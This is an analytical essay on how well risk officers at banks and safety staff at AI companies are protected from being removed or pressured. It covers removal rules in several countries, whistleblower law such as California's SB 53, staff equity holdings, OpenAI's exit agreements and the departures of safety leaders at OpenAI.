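In a simple version of the model, the risk manager gets the same reward whichever trade succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that reward. He then approves a trade 70% of the time if it has a 70% chance of success, and 30% of the time if it has a 30% chance. The trader's chance of a bonus is therefore 49% (70% of 70%) from the safer trade and 9% (30% of 30%) from the riskier one. She will ignore the evidence only if the riskier trade's bonus is more than 5.4 times the safer trade's. If nobody checked her trades, she would ignore it if the bonus were more than 2.3 times as large.

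| How often the evidence is right | Bonus ratio that tempts her with no risk manager | Bonus ratio that tempts her with a risk manager |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The risk manager has the same power to say no in every row. When the evidence is good, it takes a much larger bonus to tempt the trader if he is present. When the evidence is right only 55% of the time, a bonus just over one and a half times as large is enough to make her ignore it, and his presence makes little difference.

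The model favours the risk officer by assuming that he sees everything the trader sees. Suppose instead that her evidence is right 70% of the time and he sees none of it. He will then approve both trades equally often, so a bonus 2.3 times as large will tempt her, just as it would if he weren't there. He may look strict because he will still block many trades, but he will block good ones as often as bad ones. Credit Suisse's separate risk team was partly in this position over Archegos.

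In the model, a risk manager also has less influence if the trader's bonus, or his own, rises more steeply with profit. Even if the risk manager's pay is flat, he loses influence when the riskier trade becomes riskier still, because the trader gains from the larger possible profit but doesn't bear the larger possible loss. A bank could therefore keep the same CRO, with the same rank and reporting line, and get less protection from him just as its traders moved into more dangerous products.

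One remedy in the model is to charge more for capital when a trade goes against the evidence. A high enough charge always makes the trader follow the evidence. But if the bank sets the charge using market prices, and investors are underestimating the risk, the charge will be too low. Landier and colleagues cite the Swiss bank UBS, which passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for the risks they were taking.

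Traders can also share their gains with the risk manager, for instance by offering him a better-paid job on the trading side. The more a trader stands to make from a risky trade, the more she can offer. Higher bonuses therefore make traders keener to take risks and better able to win over the risk manager.

Competition between banks may also weaken risk functions. In the model in Bouvard and Lee's *Risk Management Failures* (2016), banks compete to reach good trades first, and careful checking is harder to justify when time is short. If some banks stop checking, the others have less time and more reason to stop as well. Each bank's decision makes sense, but as a group they would do better if all kept checking. A bank that keeps a strong risk function while its rivals abandon theirs could therefore look worse than they do for years.

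## What stops a company from removing a risk officer who objects?

A chief risk officer with high rank and good pay can still lose her job for objecting. Regulators in several countries have tried to make such dismissals harder through rules known as removal protections.

The weakest rules against removing a chief risk officer (CRO) require the board to approve the dismissal or the bank to give its reasons. Stronger rules involve outsiders by requiring the bank to announce the dismissal publicly or notify its supervisor. Some countries also give the CRO a fixed term. The strongest protection is a legal ban on dismissing someone for doing their job, which EU law gives to data protection officers but not to CROs. This ranking is rough, because a board that asks hard questions may protect a CRO better than a notice to a supervisor who doesn't act on it.

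### Approval by the board

Under the EU's 2013 banking directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without approval from the board in its supervisory role, meaning the directors who oversee the executives. A chief executive who wants to remove the head of risk must therefore persuade those directors first, and the head of risk has a chance to respond. But the rule doesn't define what counts as a good enough reason. At HBOS, the non-executive directors seem to have been against Paul Moore, so requiring their approval might not have saved his job.

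Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, enforced the rule against RBC Investor Services, which looks after assets for investment funds. It fined the bank €120,000 for dismissing its CRO without asking the board, Delano reported, or about €98 for each of the bank's 1,220 employees in Luxembourg. The CSSF said the bank immediately took steps "to ensure future compliance", but did not mention the CRO getting the job back.

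Nobody has suggested publicly that this CRO had objected to anything, and the board might well have approved the dismissal if asked. The fine shows that a regulator will enforce the rule, but also that a bank can break it and be penalized only afterwards. It doesn't show how many chief executives have decided against dismissing a CRO because they would have had to explain it to directors. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often CROs left before and after a country adopted the rule, counting resignations as well as dismissals.

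### Telling the public and the supervisor

Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a bank's board should approve the "appointment, dismissal and other changes to the CRO position". The bank should also announce any removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

When a bank removes its CRO, it tells investors that she has left but explains why only to the supervisor. That is a reasonable compromise, because the bank can tell the supervisor that she was not good enough without ruining her career. But the supervisor hears the bank's version of events. HBOS told the FSA that Moore had agreed to leave, which he denies. The supervisor also doesn't have to act on what it hears.

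The Central Bank of Bahrain (2018) made this guidance binding by changing "should" to "must", and specified that a bank has to disclose a removal "for any reason".

Bahrain's central bank had already gone further in one respect by deciding in 2014 that banks need its written approval before they dismiss or suspend anyone in risk, compliance or internal audit, including junior risk officers, according to RegAlert's *Prior Approval Required for Dismissal of Persons in Control Functions* (2014). However, the central bank had only ten days to respond, and its silence counted as consent. A bank could also suspend someone immediately, which would take her off the loan she was objecting to even if the central bank later refused to approve her dismissal.

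In Britain, regulators must approve a bank's CRO before she starts, and the bank must tell them when she stops doing the job and why. The notification requirement covers resignations as well as dismissals, whereas the Basel text doesn't cover resignations.

British banks also have to obtain regulatory references when they hire for senior posts. A candidate's employers over the previous six years must disclose matters such as a finding that she broke the regulators' conduct rules. The references are meant to stop people with a bad record from moving quietly between banks, and they do less to protect a good officer from a bad employer. A bank could even use them against her, because a CRO who knows that a disciplinary finding would appear in her references for six years may prefer to leave before the bank opens a case, however weak the case is. But the bank can't offer to conceal real misconduct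 in return for her resignation, because the rules forbid agreements that limit what it discloses in a reference.

### Fixed terms in India

The Reserve Bank of India's *Risk Management Systems* (2017), a central bank circular, requires commercial banks to appoint the chief risk officer (CRO) for a fixed term. A bank can transfer or remove the CRO early only with the board's approval, and must report the transfer or removal to the central bank's supervision department. A listed bank must also tell the stock exchanges about any change of CRO. The central bank later imposed much the same conditions on large urban co-operative banks, and kept them for commercial banks in its latest governance rules (Reserve Bank of India, 2025).

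The circular doesn't specify how long the term should be, so a bank could appoint its CRO for one year and decline to renew. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (2026) published a draft that would ordinarily give the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit terms of at least three years. The consultation closed on 9 July, and the draft rules would take effect on 1 January 2027.

The draft would also make banks report any "premature transfer, removal or exit" of the CRO within five working days, with reasons. The word "exit" would cover resignations. For the heads of compliance and internal audit, banks would have to notify the central bank at least five working days before an early exit. This difference is odd because a supervisor can much more easily ask a bank to reconsider a departure before it happens.

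A fixed term protects a CRO less as it runs out. Suppose hers runs from January 2027 to January 2030. If she objects to a large loan in mid-2027, the chief executive must either keep her for two and a half years or ask the board to remove her. If she objects in November 2029, he can wait two months. She also knows in 2029 that she needs him to support her reappointment, or at least not to oppose it. A longer term with no reappointment would remove the pressure to please him. But a bank that had chosen its CRO poorly, as Silicon Valley Bank did, would keep that person for longer unless the directors were willing to remove them.

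### A ban on dismissal for doing the job

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids companies from dismissing or penalising a data protection officer for performing her tasks. The company also can't tell her how to perform them, and she reports directly to its highest level of management. The GDPR doesn't, however, require anyone to approve or announce her dismissal.

It is hard to show why a company dismissed a risk officer. The European Court of Justice's *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022) concerned a German company that made a woman its head of legal affairs in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both kinds of work. The GDPR bans companies from dismissing data protection officers for doing their job, so it did not protect her if restructuring was the real reason.

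German law did help her, because it allows a company that must have a data protection officer to end her employment only for "just cause". Just cause means facts so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the company to keep her until her notice period ended. The company must act within two weeks of learning of those facts. The protection continues for a year after she stops being the officer. The lower German courts decided that a restructuring was not just cause, so the dismissal was invalid.

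The company appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the European Court of Justice whether a country could protect these officers more strictly than the GDPR does. The European court ruled that it could, as long as this did not undermine the GDPR's aims. A law would undermine them if it forced a company to keep an officer who no longer had the professional qualities for the work or wasn't doing it properly. The European court accepted stricter German rules again in February 2023, according to the law firm HEUKING's *ECJ strengthens position of data protection officers*.

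Voiding a dismissal is a much stronger remedy than fining the company. The Luxembourg bank paid a €120,000 fine but could still replace its CRO, whereas if a German company loses in court, its data protection officer stays in the job.

The German protection may not suit CROs. Some German lawyers object that it puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time after appointment. This would be a bigger problem with a CRO, because a data protection officer mainly checks whether a company obeys the law, while a CRO has to judge which risks are worth taking. A board may have good reason to replace a CRO whose judgement is mediocre, but mediocrity would probably not count as just cause.

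The narrower GDPR ban would suit a CRO better, but she would still have to prove why she was dismissed. KPMG attributed Moore's departure partly to bad relationships with the retail division, so a court would have had to decide whether he lost his job for handling people badly or for telling them things they did not want to hear.

### How a chief executive could get round the rules

Imagine that a CRO who earns £500,000 a year tells her chief executive in March that buying a smaller lender would break the bank's risk limits. He wants to remove her before the board votes on the purchase in May.

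To dismiss her openly, he needs the directors' approval, and they may wonder why he can't wait two months. The bank then has to announce her removal and explain it to the supervisor. So he offers her £750,000 to resign "to pursue other opportunities". If she refuses, he will ask the board to dismiss her. If the board sides with her, she goes on working for a man who tried to sack her. If it doesn't, she leaves with perhaps £250,000 in notice pay, and future employers will have seen the announcement.

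The publicity meant to protect her is now a reason for her to accept. Because the bank has not formally removed her, it can argue that it didn't need the board's approval or an announcement. The British rule and the Indian draft would still require the bank to tell the supervisor, but it would list "resignation" as the reason on the form. A supervisor who wanted to know more would have to ask her privately, preferably before May.

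He could also abolish her post, perhaps by merging risk and compliance under a new "chief control officer" and appointing somebody else. HBOS did something similar when it put Moore's duties under a new group risk director. The Basel Committee's phrase "other changes to the CRO position" seems to cover this, so the board should still vote. But the directors would be voting on an organisation chart, and might not realise that they were deciding whether to keep the person who opposed the purchase. Of the rules described here, only Germany's protection for data protection officers clearly prevents removal by reorganisation.

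He could instead keep her in her post but cut her budget by a third, so that she loses the analysts who were checking the smaller lender's loans. No rule on removal applies, because she is still the CRO. The Basel Committee wants the board to approve her budget, so a cut in the annual plan would need the board's approval, but a company-wide hiring freeze that coincides with three resignations in her department might not.

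If she takes the £750,000, she will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement, as Moore did. Under British law, the agreement can't stop her from making a legally protected disclosure, such as telling a regulator about wrongdoing. The Basel Committee also wants staff to be able to raise material concerns with the supervisor without fear of reprisal. But buying a risky lender is not wrongdoing, and unless the supervisor asks, she may decide it is safest to say nothing. Her successor may never learn what she thought of the purchase.

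The Reserve Bank of India's draft partly guards against this by protecting the objection as well as the officer. If someone wants to take a risk against the chief risk officer's (CRO's) advice without doing enough to reduce it, the decision passes to the next level of authority, unless the board itself is deciding. The board or its risk committee hears about every such case. Dismissing the CRO after she has given her advice therefore doesn't remove her objection. The drawback is that she would be only an adviser, with no vote on the committees that approve loans.

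### What protects people at AI companies

These bank rules do not cover AI companies, where the main legal protections are for whistleblowers. The most specific protection is in SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most people in an AI company's risk function.

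A developer may not retaliate against one of these employees for disclosing certain information, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. She can disclose it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's safety requirements or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

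The law also makes her case easier to prove than a data protection officer's would be under the GDPR alone. She has to show that her disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

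The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former employees, whereas SB 53's provisions cover only employees. But a safety officer who thinks a lawful release is unwise has no breach to report.

Anthropic adds its own promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously or by name, and choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect people who report from retaliation. It also gives the board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, so executives can't keep a complaint from the directors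 by rejecting it.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone who signs one may still raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists. The promise goes further than SB 53, which protects disclosures to officials and colleagues but not to the public. However, it doesn't mention ordinary confidentiality agreements, so a former employee could call a release reckless but might not be free to publish the test results behind that view.

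The policy is voluntary, so an employee who suffered retaliation would probably need to rely on SB 53 or another law in court.

### Protecting the person or the office

All of these protections are for people who report something, whereas a CRO's protections are for someone who holds an office and whose consent or advice is supposed to affect a decision. The difference matters most when a company is content to keep the person but wants them to change their advice or give their consent.

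Suppose a safety officer at a Californian AI company refuses to approve a model and writes to her boss that it could help somebody make a weapon capable of killing thousands. Her memo is probably a protected disclosure, because her boss has authority over her. If he fired her the next day, she would have a strong case. Instead, he leaves her title and salary alone and asks the head of product to decide on releases from now on.

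She could argue that taking the decision away from her was itself retaliation, and she might be right. But the model would probably be on sale long before a court agreed with her. SB 53 does not require the company to get a safety officer's approval, or to tell anyone that it has replaced her. If she had objected that the tests were too rushed to show whether the model was dangerous, she might not even have had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific danger.

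Anthropic's policy protects the post more than SB 53 does. It commits the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant releases, so executives could not abolish the post unless the board changed the policy. But the policy does not say who can appoint or remove the officer, or require the company to announce or explain a removal. That matters little while a co-founder holds the post. If a hired successor blocked a release, the chief executive could give the post to someone more agreeable without breaking the policy. The removed officer could keep a job at Anthropic, a salary and the right to report violations.

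## What do AI safety staff stand to gain from their employer's valuation?

A safety officer who loses her say over releases would probably keep her job and her shares, and at a leading AI company the shares can be worth far more than the salary. Bank rules limit how much a risk officer's pay can depend on the business she checks, but AI companies face no such rules and pay most of their staff, including safety staff, partly in equity.

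### Grants, vesting and sales

Equity usually comes in one of two forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. Both normally vest over several years, meaning the employee earns them gradually. Under a typical four-year schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half and loses the rest.

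Options from a company's early years can be worth almost as much as shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 for $83 each, so the average option was worth about $80.

Employees of a private company can't easily sell their shares. They mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy from staff. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic finished a similar sale in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares, but employees sold less because they chose to hold on until the company went public,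 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*.

After a public offering, employees can usually sell their shares on the stock market only when a lock-up ends. During a lock-up, insiders agree not to sell, so that a flood of shares doesn't push down the price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four more batches, which also include other holders' shares, follow between 15 December and 2 February. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion shares comes after the company reports its results for 2026. A safety lead at Anthropic may therefore be able to sell some of her shares now but have to wait months to sell the rest.

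### What the holdings are worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). With 13.4 billion shares outstanding, that closing price made the company worth about $1.4 trillion.

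EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates from the final prospectus that the shares behind Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion at the offering price, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. This is before tax and before the roughly $5 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options.

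The average overstates what most employees own, because early employees hold so much. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If the 2,800 figure is right, about half the staff hold more than $10 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, puts the number holding more than $100 million at 400 or more. None of these figures is specific to safety staff.

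According to Cameron, each of the seven co-founders, including Responsible Scaling Officer Jared Kaplan, is worth more than $20 billion. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, which is less than 1.5% of $20 billion.

OpenAI is still private, though it filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* noted in September that Sam Altman had since said the offering wouldn't happen in 2026. It has reportedly moved to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion,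 after investors showed too little interest in a larger round at $1.4 trillion or more. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

Less is known about what OpenAI's employees own. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Until OpenAI goes public, its employees can sell their shares only when the company arranges or allows a sale.

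### What a delay costs a safety lead

A hypothetical safety lead earns $400,000 a year and holds $10 million in her employer's shares. Her team finds that a new model's safeguards are easy to get around, and she wants to delay the release by three months to fix them. She expects the delay to cut the company's valuation by 3%, which would cost her $300,000, or nine months' salary.

Her colleagues would lose money too. If she worked at Anthropic, a 3% fall from the offering price would cost its employees about $7 billion in total, or $1.3 million each on average. She would have to defend the delay to colleagues who know roughly how much it is costing them.

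If she had already sold $8 million of her shares and put the money in a fund that invests in thousands of companies, the delay would cost her $60,000, or less than two months' salary. Diversifying would therefore have removed most of her conflict of interest.

But she may not be able to sell that much, because she can sell only what has vested. If $4 million of her $10 million is unvested and she sells the rest, the delay still costs her $120,000. A new grant every year would also rebuild her exposure.

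The 3% is an assumption, and even the direction is uncertain. On 30 November, the day Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, the company's shares rose by about 16%. The pause may not have caused the rise, since the shares were already recovering from a fall in technology stocks. But a safety lead who expected the announcement to lose her money would have been wrong, at least that day. If a delay only postpones profits, the price may recover when the model comes out, so she would lose little unless she had to sell before then.

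Ordinary price movements are also much larger than 3%. A holding worth $10 million at Anthropic's offering price would have been worth $8.9 million at the low and $12.8 million on 30 November. Someone whose wealth can change by more than $1 million in a day may not think much about $300,000, though she will think about it a great deal if she has begun checking the share price every morning.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

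Safety staff who hold equity can lose money by being cautious if their caution lowers the share price. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI could also take away former employees' equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He wrote that he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. He refused, although he believed this would cost him his vested equity. He told the New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and estimated elsewhere that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

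On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should never have been in the documents, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. A few days later Vox published more documents, including company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. He may have signed without reading them closely, but departing employees faced the same pressure either way.

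OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose his shares by refusing to sign, though he couldn't have known that when he refused.

OpenAI's power to stop people from selling their equity may have mattered as much as its power to cancel it. Shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't take part in its tender offers. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million in some past offers, but had limited former employees to $2 million. The company then said it would treat both groups alike.

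OpenAI says it never took anyone's equity, which is true as far as anyone knows, but this is a weak defence because the threat of taking it could keep people quiet without being carried out. The agreement was also secret, so an outsider who noticed that former safety staff weren't criticising OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used such promises. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it was removing them from its standard agreements.

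Going public weakens this kind of control. Once the lock-up has ended and an employee has listed shares in her own brokerage account, she can sell them without her employer's permission. The company still controls any equity that hasn't vested.

### Does equity change what people say and do?

No published study appears to have measured whether equity affects safety decisions at an AI company. The nearest evidence is Schneider's study of internal auditors, which found that pay tied to the share price made them more lenient but share ownership did not. This is only mildly reassuring, because no one in the study stood to lose nine months' salary.

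The most likely harm is to judgement, as it is with a risk officer's bonus. An honest safety lead may still accept a safeguard a little too easily or ask for fewer extra tests, and anyone else would find this very hard to detect.

Equity can also delay a resignation. If the safety lead's unvested $4 million vests evenly over two years, she receives about $167,000 in shares for each month she stays, five times her monthly salary. If she decides in March that the company is no longer acting responsibly, she could easily persuade herself that she'll have more influence by staying until the autumn. She may be right, since losing its most worried member would weaken the safety team.

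The evidence that equity discourages staff from criticising their employer is mixed. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic was then a few weeks from publishing its prospectus, which was about the worst time for someone who cared only about the share price to say this.

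So equity doesn't stop everyone from speaking up. But neither man's holding is public, and Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, so he may have had little vested equity to protect. Hubinger was also talking about future systems, and said the risk from current models was low. Telling the company that a model due out next week was unsafe would be a harder test of his independence. Nobody can count the people who had similar doubts and kept quiet, either.

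Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what the company would give up for safety. A prospectus is a sales document written by lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what safety staff think. But a safety lead who speaks bluntly in public may now be contradicting something her employer has told investors.

As its defenders argue, equity also gives safety staff a reason to prevent a catastrophe, because their shares would be worthless afterwards, but this incentive is weak. Suppose a safety lead owns $10 million in shares, delaying a release would cost her $300,000, and releasing the model on time has a 1% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company. Going ahead would cost her $100,000 on average, which is less than the delay would. Her shares give her a reason to delay only if the chance of an accident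 is above 3%, which is far more risk than the public would want her to accept. If the accident might also kill her, she has a much stronger reason to be careful, but she would have that reason without owning any shares.

A better argument is that equity can make safety staff financially independent. If the safety lead sells $8 million of shares and pays a little over a third in tax, she keeps about $5 million, or 12 years' salary. She can then oppose her chief executive without worrying about her mortgage, which few bank risk officers can do. Until she sells, though, the same shares discourage her from speaking up. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth, but a company shouldn't rely on its safety staff to do the same.

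### Promises to give the money away

Fore reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that employees had also pledged shares worth billions, and that the company would match them. Kanchwala's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* summarises a New York Times report that some employees have been looking into donations worth millions since the offering.

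These pledges make personal greed a less likely motive. A founder with $20 billion who gives away 80% will keep $4 billion, so a 3% fall in the valuation costs him personally $120 million instead of $600 million. But the other $480 million comes out of what he can give to causes he cares about. If he believes his donations will save lives, he may mind that loss more than a personal one, and he will feel more justified in minding it. The pledge would make him more independent if he gave the shares now to a foundation that sold them quickly.

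### Cash, early sales, recusal and overseers without shares

Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove the conflict of interest for new employees, but not for those who already own shares, and it would make hiring harder. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion the following June. A researcher who received $1 million in shares that December would have had around $5 million by June. A safety researcher who received the same amount in cash would still have had $1 million, and might well have asked to move to a research role paid in shares.

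It is cheaper for the company to let safety staff sell early, either by exempting them from the lock-up or by giving them priority in a tender offer. But many people won't sell if they have the choice, as Anthropic's sale in April showed. Those who kept their shares did very well. However, The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that employees of the chip company Cerebras who kept their shares after its public offering saw them fall sharply within six months. To protect the judgement of its safety staff, a company would probably have to require them to sell down to some limit, such as one year's salary, and pay them extra for the gains they might miss.

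At a listed company, insider trading law can also restrict when a safety lead sells her shares. She may know about a dangerous test result before investors do, and selling while she knows it could be illegal. She can avoid this by agreeing to a fixed schedule of sales well in advance. With a schedule, she also doesn't have to decide whether to sell her shares in the same week that she decides whether to delay a model.

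Recusal means that people with a financial interest in a decision take no part in it. A judge who owned shares in a company, for example, would not hear a case against it. Cameron cites an estimate that the offering made nearly every Anthropic employee a millionaire. A strict recusal rule would therefore exclude almost everyone who understands the models, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A milder rule could let shareholders provide evidence and advice but leave the decision to somebody who owns no shares.

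The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are already overseers of this kind. Anthropic describes them as "financially disinterested", and they elect most of the board through special shares that carry no right to the company's money. If a delay cut Anthropic's valuation by 3%, the trustees would lose no money.

Having no shares doesn't make someone cautious. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he is not widely seen as an opponent of fast releases. Ambition, loyalty and the wish to beat a rival can bias a decision even when no money is involved.

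The trustees also aren't closely involved in most decisions, because a Risk Report doesn't normally need their approval. The founders and employees, who Mowshowitz thinks could overrule the trustees, own a great deal of equity. The directors the trustees elect may own shares too, since non-founder directors were among those who could sell on the first day. Anthropic could fix that last problem fairly easily by paying those directors in cash.

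## How have AI companies treated their safety leaders and staff?

Safety employees have reasons not to upset their employer, including the shares they own and what they have seen happen to colleagues who did. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, where several safety leaders resigned, changed jobs or lost them between 2024 and 2026.

The bank cases suggest checking whether executives first excluded someone in a risk or safety role, then moved or replaced them, and finally got them to leave. No bank clearly followed this whole sequence, and neither did OpenAI in any of these cases.

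### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team had less than four years to work out how to keep AI systems safe when they are much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

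OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team never got it, according to a Fortune report that The Obsolete Newsletter cites. This resembles cutting a risk function's budget while leaving its head in place. However, the team researched future systems and didn't decide whether to release current ones, so withholding the computing power didn't remove a check on any particular model.

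Sutskever's departure had another cause. Unlike any of the bank risk officers, he had tried to remove his boss. In November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reversed himself under pressure and never returned to the office.

In the spring of 2024 OpenAI also dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. According to The Information, one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on safety and was an ally of Sutskever, and the other, Pavel Izmailov, had spent time on the safety team. The publication said it was unclear what they had leaked. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its dismissals in 2026.

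### How unusual were the resignations?

Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left over the few months to August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and not ready for it. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

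Researchers change jobs often, so some of these people would have left anyway. In October 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter looked up the 29 OpenAI authors of four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that five still worked there. The group had lost roughly a third of its remaining members each year, which is much slower than losing half in a few months. The ordinary rate may be lower still, because the 29 included people who left to start Anthropic.

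One of those five, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, was about to leave too. When he resigned that October, OpenAI split up his team. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's, but said those limits had "become too much" for him.

Brundage left on good terms, though, and OpenAI offered to support his new work. His farewell message is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI punished dissent, because he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate how much raising concerns will hurt them. He was senior and well liked, so speaking up may have been less risky for him than for a new tester. He said some colleagues were sad to see him go because he had been willing to ask awkward questions, which suggests they thought few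 others would.

His exit looks most like James Vanasek's retirement from Washington Mutual. Both men had warned their employers, and neither appears to have been forced out.

### Changes at the top of Preparedness

The Preparedness team was the closest thing OpenAI had to a bank's risk function, because it tested models for catastrophic risks before release. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set it up in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to reasoning research.

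OpenAI told staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had for a time been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Mądry's move to reasoning research is similar to that of Madelyn Antoncic, whom Lehman moved to another post a year before it collapsed. In both cases the company kept the person and gave someone else the job of checking risk. But Mądry's move doesn't show that he had opposed anything. Reasoning was an important area of research, and a good scientist might have wanted to work on it.

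His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, lasted about eight months. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team, because years of management had taken him away from hands-on work. The move doesn't look like a punishment. But OpenAI hadn't publicly announced either man's departure from the post, so outsiders learned from journalists and a LinkedIn page who was responsible for catastrophic risks.

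OpenAI then divided the team's work among several other teams. The Safety Advisory Group took charge of safety governance, and its chair would serve a one-year term. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that rotation would balance experience with "fresh and timely perspectives". But a chair who will soon need another job at the company has the same conflict of interest as a head of audit on rotation.

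At HBOS, limits rose after experienced risk staff left, and there are hints of the same pattern at OpenAI. The week before Candela's announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The day after the announcement, the company published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall, but complained that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test models specially trained for certain risky tasks.

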